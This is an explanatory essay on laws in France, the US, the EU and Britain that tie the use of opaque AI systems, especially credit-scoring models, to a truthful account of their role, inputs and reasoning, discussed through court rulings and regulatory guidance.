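# Making AI deployment conditional on a truthful description of what the system does

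## What it means to make use depend on description

A description requirement allows an organisation to use an AI system only if someone can truthfully say what the system does. The description must cover what information the system receives, how it gets from that information to its output, and what part the output plays in a decision. The rule governs deployment, meaning any real use of a system, whether a company releases it to the public or a bank uses it internally. How much the rule would block depends on how much anyone can truthfully say about a system, which for many current systems is less than an outsider would expect.

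*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented case in which a bank scores loan applications with a model trained on the records of past customers. A 32-year-old with a yearly income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her current account applies for a loan, and the bank's automated system turns her down. The bank writes that her balance is too low and suggests that she raise it to $14,000 and apply again.

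To send that letter honestly, the bank would have to know whether the model's score decided the application or a loan officer weighed it against other things, and which facts about her went into the score. It would also have to know that the balance caused the rejection. This is the hardest to establish, because nobody at the bank wrote the rule that produced the score.

### Written rules and learned models

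Credit scoring used statistics long before its methods became opaque. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) dates the discipline to 1941, when Durand used a statistical method to sort instalment loans into groups. A traditional scorecard gives the applicant points for each of several facts, adds them up and compares the total with a pass mark. Statistics may have set the points, but the card fits on a page and a clerk could work it by hand. The clerk can also see where an applicant who fails lost points.

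A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical values set by training on data rather than from rules written by a person. The developer chooses a general mathematical form with many adjustable numbers, then runs a procedure that gradually changes those numbers until the model's predictions fit the outcomes of past cases. In the bank's case, the data are thousands of old loans and whether each borrower repaid. The developer chooses the data and the procedure, but nobody decides what any particular number will end up doing.

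Lenders have a reason to accept this because the predictions are often better. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* cites a 2015 benchmark by Lessmann and colleagues that compared 41 methods on several credit datasets. Methods that combine many models gained three to five points on a standard measure of how reliably a model ranks defaulters above people who repay.

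The developer of such a model can print out every number in it, so secrecy is seldom the difficulty. The printout of a small decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no questions, reads as a set of rules. A random forest combines the answers of many such trees, and a neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units joined by adjustable connections, or weights, of which the largest networks have billions. A reader learns almost nothing from the complete printout of either. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the result of ordinary training as a web of connections "that no human can easily decipher". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the strategies the company's models learn "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". In a passage that Computer Weekly quotes, *International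 AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that how and why general-purpose models behave as they do is "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

An opaque system is one whose reasoning nobody can state in terms that a competent person could follow and check. Many learned models are not opaque in this sense. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) exempts certain small trained models, along with systems built from explicit symbols and rules, and attributes the problem to large datasets and deep neural networks. A rule aimed at opacity would therefore not cover some machine learning. It might also cover less over time if interpretability (the study of what happens inside learned models) makes large models easier to describe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports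 that some leading developers now use interpretability methods to supplement their safety evaluations, but that it is unclear how broadly useful the newer methods are or whether they outperform simple alternatives.

### Role, inputs and reasoning

The bank's three questions correspond to three things a description can cover. A system's role is the part its output plays in a decision or action, from one consideration among many to the whole decision. Its inputs are the information it receives when someone uses it. These include the applicant's age, income and balance, but not the old loan files, which are training data. Its reasoning is the process inside the model that leads from the inputs to the output, whether or not that process resembles human thought.

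French administrative law already divides the subject in nearly this way. In 2017 the prime minister issued a decree, *Décret no 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (2017), which added two articles to the code on relations between the public and the administration. Article R. 311-3-1-1 concerns the notice that an agency must put on any individual decision based on algorithmic processing. The notice gives the purpose of the processing and reminds the person of the right to ask for its rules. data.gouv.fr's *Fiche pratique : l'obligation de mention explicite* offers agencies a template, with calculating the amount of tax due as its example of a purpose. Article R. 311-3-1-2 sets out what the agency must then tell a person who asks:

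1. the degree to which the algorithmic processing contributed to the decision, and in what way;
2. the data it processed and their sources;
3. the parameters of the processing and, where relevant, their weighting, as applied to the person's situation;
4. the operations that the processing carried out.

Item 1 covers the program's role, item 2 its inputs, and items 3 and 4 its reasoning. The words "parameters" and "weighting" show that the drafters had in mind a formula, such as one that calculates a family allowance from income and number of children. An agency that used a large neural network could satisfy the wording of items 3 and 4 by handing over billions of weights, but article R. 311-3-1-2 also requires the information to be in intelligible form. The decree makes an exception for secrets protected by law, but not for an agency that has the numbers and cannot make them intelligible.

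The distinction between inputs and reasoning is older than the decree. *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes* (Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) quotes the original French data protection law of 1978, which gave people a right to know and contest the "informations" (inputs) and "raisonnements" (reasoning) used in automated processing whose results someone held against them. The system's role has become prominent more recently. Under article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, a person affected by certain decisions made with a high-risk system can obtain an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

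American credit law at first appears to require less. A lender that refuses credit must state its principal reasons, a duty that *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces to the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, writes the detailed rules, known as Regulation B, and publishes an official interpretation of them. Under its *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without elaborating.

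This duty goes beyond disclosing inputs. A lender that calls the account balance a principal reason is claiming that the balance moved the score more than income or age did, which is a claim about how the model produced the score. Anyone can verify that claim on a scorecard, which assigns points to each factor separately. One method that the CFPB accepts is to pick out the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed. A model in which the effect of income depends on age, balance and a dozen other things has no separate points for income, so the lender must first choose a method for estimating how much each factor affected the score. The accuracy of those estimates then has to be tested separately.

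### Three strengths of rule

Rules about describing AI systems differ most in what happens when the organisation has little to say. The weakest kind is "publish what you know". A bank under such a rule would put a page about its scoring model on its website, and if it knew little, the page would be short. A stronger kind is "explain on request", under which a refused applicant can ask the bank for an answer about her own case. The strongest is "do not use what you cannot explain", under which the bank must be able to explain the model before using it. Only this last kind is a description requirement. The others are duties to explain, which a bank can breach while continuing to lend with the same model.

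*France* (Lanna, 2026) lists four obligations on French public bodies that use algorithms: to provide general information, to flag the use of an algorithm in individual decisions, to explain on request, and to disclose source code. A body may fully automate a decision only if it has enough control over the processing to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied to them. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale, worded much like the present law, had an explanatory note that gives the purpose as stopping the administration from making automatic decisions with algorithms that it no longer controls and cannot explain, including deep learning. The Constitutional Council set a similar limit in a 2018 ruling.

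A right to an explanation on request has proved weak in practice. Ducros and colleagues report a trial in which researchers used their information rights to ask about fourteen public and private algorithms, ranging from a metro turnstile to a model that estimates the risk of tax fraud. They received six answers on the substance, five of which were refusals. The sixth came from the public employment service, which sent the source code of a program for prioritising jobseekers' emails. Fourteen requests is a small sample, and many of the failures may have been due more to unwilling or disorganised offices than to opaque models. But under an explain-on-request rule, an office that never replies can keep running its algorithm, so it has little reason to find out whether it could have replied.

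In the United States, the CFPB stated the strongest rule for lenders in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which concluded that the law does not permit creditors to use complex algorithms if that leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. The agency withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page, but the duty to give reasons survives. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary of the April 2026 amendments by the law firm Cooley, lists changes on other subjects, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* treats the statutory requirements and the official interpretation as unaffected. One can therefore still make the circular's argument, though without the regulator's endorsement, that a lender that owes accurate reasons for every refusal and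 cannot get them from its model breaks the law each time the model refuses someone.

### What the description is of, and who it is for

In the bank's case, "the AI" could mean the model, the trained numbers that turn an applicant's details into a score. It could also mean the whole system, which also includes the data sources, the pass mark, any rule that automatically refuses certain people, and the loan officer who reviews borderline cases. Or the question could be about a single decision, the refusal of this applicant.

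An accurate description of a model can be a false description of the lending decision it contributes to. The CFPB addresses this in its comments on lenders that combine a score with human judgement. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and an officer then refuses her, the stated reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the score used the same factors. If her score is borderline and the officer refuses her after further review, the reasons must come from both the score and the review. A bank that sent every refused applicant an accurate account of its model would therefore misinform some of them about why they were refused.

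French court rulings show how much can depend on whether a description covers a single decision or the whole system. Family benefit offices use a risk score to select claimants for checks, after which an official examines the file and may demand money back. Claimants have argued that these demands lacked the required notice about algorithms. Ducros and colleagues collected 163 rulings from June 2022 to August 2024 in which a party relied on the legal article requiring the notice, and the argument succeeded in one. The judges almost always separated the selection from the final demand, which they treated as a human decision not based on an algorithm. That is defensible if the demand is considered alone, but it leaves out the selection, without which there would have been no check.

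A description also has to suit its reader. A refused applicant wants to correct a mistake, contest the decision or do better next time, and a few accurate sentences may be enough. The loan officer needs to know when to distrust the score. Under Recital 72 of the AI Act, quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), those who put a high-risk system to use, as the loan officer does, should be able to understand how it works and its strengths and limits. A regulator needs enough evidence to check what the bank has told everybody else. In a note to its 2022 circular, the CFPB wrote that methods that explain a model after training only approximate it, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible for less interpretable models. A technical file that satisfied a regulator on this point and the letter sent to the applicant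 would each be useless to the other reader.

### False, empty and missing descriptions

A description can fail because it is false, because it is true but uninformative, or because nobody can produce it. The CFPB's 2022 circular covers all three cases. A lender gives a false description if it ticks the closest reason on a standard form but did not actually use that factor. A lender that tells an applicant she did not reach the qualifying score is telling the truth, but Regulation B treats that statement as insufficient. If a lender cannot explain a decision because it does not understand its own model, the CFPB held that this is no defence. The bans on false and uninformative reasons rest on Regulation B and its official commentary, which the CFPB did not withdraw when it withdrew the circular.

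Some descriptions are harder to classify as truthful or untruthful. The bank tells the applicant with $4,000 that she would have got the loan with exactly $14,000 and everything else unchanged. She may reasonably assume that $15,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold in two years, when she has saved the money and turned 34. Günther and colleagues show that with a model such as a random forest, both assumptions can be wrong even though the bank's statement is formally correct. She has no way of knowing whether the bank's model behaves this way. They propose making the bank tell her, on a card attached to the explanation, which changes in her circumstances would leave the advice valid and which might not.

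A rule-maker can, and probably should, treat these failures differently. A penalty after the fact suits a false description, since evidence can show it to be wrong. Dealing with empty descriptions requires a standard for what a description must contain, which is awkward to draft. Stopping the use of the system is the natural response only when the deployer is unable to give a description. That failure is also the easiest to hide, because a bank that would lose its model by admitting that it cannot explain a refusal has every reason to send a vague letter instead.

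## When a duty to explain becomes a ban on use

A bank that cannot explain its model may be breaking the law even where no statute mentions unexplainable models. Lawyers reach that conclusion by inference from a duty to explain. For the refused loan applicant, the inference runs as follows:

1. Whenever the bank uses the model to refuse someone, it owes her an explanation.
2. Only an accurate account of the refusal counts as an explanation.
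3. Nobody can give an accurate account of a refusal by this model.
4. The bank therefore breaks the law whenever it uses the model to refuse someone.

The argument works only if the law does not excuse a failure to explain when a full explanation is impossible. A court might excuse a bank that had told an applicant everything anyone could find out about why it turned her down. The usual answer is that the bank did not have to use this model. Similarly, a restaurant that must list allergens but cannot find out what is in a bought-in sauce can obey the law by leaving the sauce off the menu.

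An organisation that breaches a duty to explain does not necessarily have to stop using its system. If the worst that can happen is an order to write a better letter, a bank can keep its model and treat complaints as a routine expense. How close the duty comes to a ban therefore depends on what triggers it, how much the explanation must contain, whether difficulty is an excuse, and what happens to an organisation that cannot give an explanation.

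Five sets of rules come close enough to be worth testing. French law lets public bodies fully automate some decisions, on conditions that the Conseil constitutionnel (Constitutional Council) spelled out in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018). American lenders are subject to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B. Article 15(1)(h) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to information about automated decisions, and the EU's highest court, the CJEU, interpreted it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The AI Act adds duties for companies that build high-risk systems (article 13 and Annex IV) and for organisations that use them (article 86).

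| Rule | What the account must cover | Who gets it, and when | If there is no account to give |
|---|---|---|---|
| French law on fully automated decisions | How the processing applied to the person, in detail | The person, on request | The agency may not let the algorithm decide alone |
| US credit law | The specific principal reasons for a refusal | The applicant, after each refusal | The lender is liable for each refusal |
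| GDPR, article 15(1)(h) | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The person, on request | The regulator may order an explanation, impose a fine or stop the processing |
| AI Act, article 13 and Annex IV | How to interpret the output; the system's general logic | Deployers and regulators, before the system goes on the market | The provider may not market the system |
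| AI Act, article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The affected person, on request | Member states set the penalties |

### The French exclusions

In May 2018 a group of senators referred a data protection bill to the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews statutes before they take effect. Article 21 of the bill allowed public bodies to make decisions about individuals based solely on an algorithm. The senators objected that some self-learning algorithms can revise the rules they apply, so officials would not know which rules had produced a decision. They added that the public has a right to see the rules that govern it, and that nobody can publish a rule that an algorithm has not yet produced.

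The Conseil constitutionnel upheld the article only because of the limits it found there. Under paragraph 69 of the ruling, an agency may use an algorithm to assess someone's situation only by rules and criteria that the controller (the body responsible for the processing) has defined in advance. Paragraph 70 sets conditions for letting the algorithm decide alone. The decision must carry a notice that an algorithm produced it, and the agency must disclose the algorithm's main characteristics to anyone affected who asks. The person must be able to appeal within the administration, and officials may not rely solely on the algorithm to decide that appeal. If the case goes to court, the judge can also demand the algorithm's characteristics. The processing may not use sensitive data, such as health, ethnic origin or political opinions.

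The ruling derives a prohibition from the duty of disclosure. If an agency cannot explain how an algorithm works without revealing a legally protected secret, it may not base any individual decision on that algorithm alone. The protected interests include national defence and the detection of offences. For example, a tax office that kept its fraud-scoring rules confidential so that evaders could not work around them could use the score to choose which files an inspector opens, but could not have the program issue a penalty.

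This is nearly the numbered inference, and the ruling introduces it with "il en résulte que" ("it follows that"). The duty to disclose an algorithm's characteristics arises only when someone asks, and most people never will, but the ruling bars the decision for everyone in advance. The reasoning must be that the agency has to be able to answer before it decides anything, since anyone affected may ask. This turns a duty to explain on request into a condition of deployment. Much of the uncertainty about the GDPR right and article 86 of the AI Act is about whether any court will read them the same way.

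Paragraph 71 applies similar reasoning to algorithms that change. The controller must have enough mastery of the processing, and of how it evolves, to explain to the person "en détail et sous une forme intelligible" ("in detail and in an intelligible form") how it was applied to them. According to the ruling, an agency therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the controller's control and validation.

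### Models frozen after training

Developers normally fix a model's parameters when training ends, so the model does not revise itself during use and changes only when someone trains a new version. If an agency tests and approves each new version before officials rely on it, the agency can fairly say that it controlled and validated the change. As worded, the exclusion of self-revising algorithms does not cover a model that stays fixed during use.

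Freezing the model does not remove the underlying difficulty, though. The Conseil constitutionnel derived that exclusion from a wider duty to be able to explain, in detail and intelligibly, how the processing applied to the person, and a neural network is no easier to understand once it stops changing. The senators had complained that officials would not know the rules behind a decision, and an official who has several billion fixed numbers still does not know those rules. A frozen model also fits poorly with the requirement that the controller define the rules in advance. Its numbers exist before the decision, but training produced them, and the agency has at most adopted the result.

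Because the model's numbers stay the same, the agency can still rerun an old case, change one fact at a time and record when the result changes. It could reasonably offer these results as its explanation. It cannot do this with a model that has altered itself since the decision, unless it kept a copy of the earlier version. The results probably do not explain the decision "in detail", since they show what the model would have done in other cases but not how it got from this person's facts to this result.

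The ruling does not discuss frozen models. On the most natural reading, they escape the exclusion of self-revising algorithms but remain subject to the duty to explain on which that exclusion rests. An agency could easily meet that duty with a frozen scorecard or small decision tree, but probably not with a large neural network unless a method existed for describing its reasoning in the individual case. If an agency rents a model and the supplier changes it without telling the agency, the algorithm may not have revised itself in the ruling's sense, but the agency can hardly claim mastery of its evolution.

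The French rule applies only where the algorithm's output is the whole basis of the decision, so an agency that cannot explain a model may still use it to advise an official.

### Credit refusals in the United States

The duty in American credit law arises when a lender takes adverse action, which includes refusing an application, closing an account, worsening its terms or declining to raise a credit limit. Regulation B generally gives the lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant, either with the reasons or with instructions for obtaining them. Applicants who get their loan have no right to reasons. This duty is narrower than one triggered by every use, but in practice it arises wherever lenders rely on a credit model, because almost any such model will contribute to some refusals.

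The lender's reasons must be accurate, and the official comments on Regulation B forbid leaving out any factor that was a principal reason. The lender must disclose such a factor even when it will baffle the applicant, and the comments give "age of automobile" as an example. The drafters evidently expected scoring systems to rely on correlations that people would not think of as reasons.

A lender also cannot simply copy its reasons from the company that supplied the credit score. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a separate statute, requires lenders to tell applicants up to four key factors that lowered their credit score, or five in some cases. The CFPB said in its 2022 circular that this list does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for the refusal itself.

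In that circular, the agency derived the ban on algorithms that make accurate reasons impossible from the duty to give those reasons. By refusing to accept a lender's ignorance of its own methods as a defence, it closed the gap that the restaurant example illustrates. The lender chooses the technology, and its duty is the same whichever it chooses.

The circular also gave reasons why the duty should influence a lender's choice of model, not only the letter that follows. It cited a federal appeals court's 2004 reasoning that lenders who know they must explain their decisions will be discouraged from discriminating. That effect depends on lenders thinking about explanation before they refuse anyone. When Congress created the duty in 1976, it also wanted refused applicants to learn how to improve their standing and to correct mistakes in the lender's information. A lender that guesses at its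 reasons defeats both purposes, and may lead the applicant to try to fix something that didn't affect the decision.

The resulting ban is narrower than it may sound, because a lender needs accurate principal reasons but does not need to follow the model's reasoning from beginning to end. If a method can reliably identify the factors that counted most against each applicant, the lender may use a model that is otherwise opaque. The ban's reach therefore depends on how reliable such methods are, a technical question that the statute does not settle.

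The agency's withdrawal of the circular in May 2025 left the duty to give specific and accurate reasons in force, but it affects who is likely to press the argument. Under the Act, a refused applicant can sue for her actual losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000, and a court can order the lender to comply. She can no longer cite a current agency document that settles whether an unexplainable model is lawful, and the lender's lawyers will presumably argue that the withdrawal proves the point was never obvious. But the circular mostly quoted the statute, the regulation and the comments. A court can read those sources together itself, and it is hard to see how it would avoid the circular's conclusion once it found as a fact that the lender could not identify its reasons.

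### The GDPR right after the Austrian credit case

Under article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, a person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about her. In February 2025 the CJEU held that those words create a right to an explanation, a point lawyers had argued over for years.

The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it disclosed a score showing very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal. An Austrian federal court decided in 2019 that the firm had not given her meaningful information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that decision, declined to do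 so, saying the firm had met its obligations, although the firm had told her nothing more since the decision.

CK went to court again, and the judges in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what information the firm had to give her. The expert's list included the personal data that had gone into the score, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the firm's answer.

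The CJEU paused the case until its 2023 SCHUFA judgment on whether a credit score can itself be a decision. It then held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The firm owes this explanation however complex the processing is. The judges added that, in a case like this one, the Austrian court could find it sufficient for the firm to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

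The GDPR therefore supports much of the inference from a duty to explain to a ban on use. A firm's explanation must match what it actually did, and the difficulty of explaining it does not excuse the firm. The duty also arises without an access request, because the same phrase about meaningful information appears in articles 13 and 14, which require firms to inform people when they obtain their data.

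The judgment does not hold that a firm that cannot explain its scores must stop scoring, and the Austrian court had not asked about that. A lawyer arguing that it must would probably start from article 22, which protects people from decisions that are based solely on automated processing and seriously affect them. Such decisions are allowed in a few cases, for example where a contract requires them, provided there are safeguards that include human intervention and the chance to contest the result. The CJEU reasoned that these rights cannot fully serve their purpose if people do not understand what led to the decision. The lawyer could then argue that a decision nobody can explain lacks the safeguards it needs to be lawful.

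This argument is respectable but not secure. Article 22 does not list an explanation among its safeguards. Explanation appears only in a recital, an introductory passage that is not binding on its own. A firm could also say that CK can contest her refusal effectively if an employee examines her finances afresh, whatever the model did. If the argument failed, a ban would depend on the data protection authority, which can stop processing that breaches the GDPR but can also choose to order compliance or impose a fine.

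A more basic obstacle is that firms with opaque models can probably meet the standard. Anyone who can run a model can run it again with a higher income or a different address and report whether the answer changes. If national courts accept such reports, firms can give the required account of most models, and no ban follows. The bank's advice to raise the balance to $14,000 was such a report, and it showed that one can be formally correct and still mislead. The Luxembourg judges left the Austrian court to decide whether such a report would be enough for CK, so a stricter national court could require more.

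The European and French rulings also treat secrecy differently. Under the European ruling, a firm that invokes trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. But a firm may keep scoring people with a secret formula as long as it shows the formula to the regulator or court. A French agency with a protected secret must instead put an official in charge of the decision. The difference may be justified, since the agency exercises public power over someone who cannot go elsewhere.

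The GDPR's wording may change. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and they were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

### The AI Act's condition for entering the market

The AI Act places the main duty of description on the provider, the company that builds a high-risk system, which must meet it before anyone relies on the system. *Recital 72* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives the opacity and complexity of some systems as the reason. *Article 13* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a system's operation to be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must also prepare technical documentation for regulators, and Annex IV lists its contents. In the extract that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces,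 these include the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design decisions, what the system optimises for and the significance of its parameters.

This is a condition on deployment because a provider that cannot satisfy it may not market the system, even if no applicant ever complains. But the required description is fairly modest. Even if the developer of a neural network cannot say why one applicant scored badly, it can truthfully describe the system's general logic by stating what kind of network it is, what data it learned from and what outcome it predicts. It can also name the quantity that training optimised and report which inputs matter most on average.

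Article 13 is less clear. A loan officer can use a score sensibly if she knows how often people with that score fail to repay and for which kinds of applicant the score is unreliable. On one reading, she therefore needs good test results but no knowledge of the model's reasoning. On a stricter reading, nobody can interpret an output without knowing what produced it, which would exclude many neural networks from high-risk uses.

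The stricter reading fits poorly with a later amendment to the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, includes a list of technologies for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. The list covers generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). It would be odd to arrange for experts to assess such systems if their opacity already kept them off the market.

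Article 86 applies later, after a deployer has used a system to make a decision about someone. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 86* covers decisions based on the output of high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including some used in credit and employment. It excludes the critical infrastructure systems on that list. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already grant it. Since the GDPR right covers fully automated decisions, article 86 adds most where a human made the decision with a system's help.

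In those cases an explanation may be easy to give. A loan officer who weighed a model's score against a letter from the applicant's employer can describe both truthfully without knowing how the model works. If she simply followed the score, the main elements of the decision lie inside the model, and the decision is no easier for the bank to explain than it was under credit law.

Article 86 does not forbid a deployer that cannot give an explanation from continuing to use the system. The 2026 amendments, however, let the AI Office, the regulator within the Commission, demand explanations for itself. It oversees certain systems built on general-purpose models and those that form part of the largest online platforms. It can order a company to give access to a system and explain it, fine a company that disobeys, and impose daily penalties to obtain complete explanations during an inspection. It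 can also have a system withdrawn from the market, but that would be a separate decision.

### When the AI Act's duties apply

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, which contain article 13 and the duty to prepare the Annex IV documentation. The starting date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The legislators explained that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities.

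Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains that the exemption covers a type and model of system, so a provider that has lawfully sold one unit can keep selling others of the same design. A bank that buys a credit model in the autumn of 2027 might therefore run it for years without article 13 applying. Banks retrain such models on newer loans, and it is arguable whether retraining is a significant change of design.

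Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Cooley presents this as the deadline for all such systems, but the requirement appears in the paragraph on systems already on the market. This suggests that it ends the exemption for old public-sector systems and does not give new ones extra time.

The amending regulation did not postpone Article 86 itself. It changes articles 77 and 95 but nothing in between. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the privacy think tank FPF, shows the Act's general application beginning in August 2026 as planned. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, from the law firm Steptoe, likewise treats the date of any duty that the amendments do not address as unchanged. Formally, the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual from Austria's Sozialministerium.

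The right in article 86 may nevertheless have no effect yet. It covers high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rule that classifies those systems as high-risk, in section 1 of Chapter III, does not apply until December 2027. A possible reply is that the list is already part of the law and the right depends on nothing else.

The exemption for existing systems is harder to get around because it extends beyond Chapter III. Apart from the prohibited practices, the entire Act applies to operators of systems marketed before the postponed date only if those systems later change significantly, and operators include deployers. Read literally, this means a bank using a credit model today owes nobody an explanation under article 86 and may never owe one. The legislators' stated reasons for delay weigh against that reading, because a bank does not need a technical standard to tell a customer why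 it refused her. But the amending regulation does not resolve the conflict, and a customer who relied on article 86 in December 2026 could face a dispute over whether she had that right yet.

### A direct ban proposed in Britain

In April 2018, two months before the French ruling, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence proposed a ban that would not depend on any such inference. In its report *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, the committee considered it unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system could generate a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. It accepted that this might mean delaying some uses of deep neural networks until alternatives were available.

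The proposal was broader than any of the laws above. It covered companies as well as public bodies, it applied even if nobody had been refused anything or had asked for an explanation, and an organisation could not avoid it by having an employee sign the decision. The system itself was also to produce the explanation, whereas French and American law require the agency or the lender to provide it, using whatever method it trusts to find out what its model did.

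The government did not adopt the condition. In its response that June, it warned that too much emphasis on transparency could deter the use of AI, and that transparency was prohibitively difficult for some systems, including deep learning. The committee had largely agreed about the difficulty, but concluded that it was better to wait before using such systems for important decisions, while the government saw the difficulty as a reason not to insist on explanations.

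## Describing a system's role and inputs truthfully

The difficulty that the British government raised in 2018 mostly concerns a model's reasoning. A bank can find out a neural network's role and inputs without looking inside it. It can watch what loan officers do with the network's score and read the files that feed the network. Organisations still get the role or the inputs wrong, for example by calling a system advisory when it makes the decisions, or by treating an input as a measure of something it does not measure.

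### When an advisory score decides

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, sells banks and other firms a score that estimates how likely people are to make their payments. The dispute in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) began when a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had scored her, it told her the score and outlined its methods. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

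That was formally correct, since SCHUFA does not grant or refuse loans. But the administrative court in Wiesbaden had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU held that if a lender draws strongly on a score, so that the score plays a determining role, then producing the score is itself an automated decision under article 22 of the GDPR. The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score to OQ, and the bank could not explain it either, because banks generally do not have that information.

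The Wiesbaden finding was about low scores. A bank may turn down a high scorer for other reasons, so the score can decide the outcome for low scorers while only informing it for high scorers. The statement "Our officers take the score into account" could then be true only of high scorers.

A score's role also varies from client to client, and an applicant cannot see how her bank uses it. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes how German courts diverged after 2023 over when a score counts as decisive. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a regional court judgment, presumes that a client who pays for scores relies heavily on them, unless someone proves otherwise. Three months later OLG München (2025), an appeal court, expected the applicant to show concretely that the decision in her own case rested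 wholly or largely on the score. The Bayreuth rule seems better suited to a description requirement, because it puts the burden of proof on the firms that hold the evidence.

On 21 October 2026, Germany's top civil court considered what SCHUFA must explain about its scores, in four cases against the company. According to Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, the judges named six appeal courts that had asked too much of consumers. They also held that if a score decided whether a firm would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings. SCHUFA cannot refuse by citing business secrecy in general terms. But it won the appeals, and a court in Dresden must now examine whether each score was decisive.

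SCHUFA has since introduced a points-based score that, according to PwC Legal, lets consumers see how much each criterion counts. This is a better description of the score, but an applicant still cannot learn from it whether her bank ever lends to people with as few points as she has.

### Human review in name only

Organisations often justify calling a system "advisory" by pointing to an employee who signs off each case. France's Defender of Rights, an independent institution that takes complaints about public services, examined this practice in *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024). It considers that an official who consistently presses "confirm" without checking anything has not intervened, so the decision is fully automated whatever the agency calls it. The French conditions for fully automated decisions, such as the ban on sensitive data, then apply.

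The report's clearest case comes from Affelnet, the platform that allocates school places. The algorithm is supposed to assist the regional director of education, who is also advised by a committee. In 2021 it rejected all of one girl's school choices. Her parents, who knew her grades, asked for the information behind the decision and found that her school assessments were recorded as 0.000. The authority suggested this could mean a pupil was exempt or absent, but nobody had checked which. The Defender found no trace of the committee's involvement and concluded that the decision was entirely automatic. The Defender suspected that many other decisions were too, although only one family had complained.

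The volume of university applications raises a similar doubt. The Conseil constitutionnel accepted the ranking of applicants on the understanding that a board assesses the merits of each application. Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne received 14,777 applications for its law degree in 2018, and boards have about a month. A board working eight hours a day for twenty days would have 39 seconds per application. If ten members divided the files, each application would get six and a half minutes, enough for a brief look if the members did nothing else. A senator said that at another Paris university, the algorithm's first ranking screened out a significant proportion of applicants before any human had considered them. The statement "a board examines your application" was false for those applicants, even if the board examined the rest carefully.

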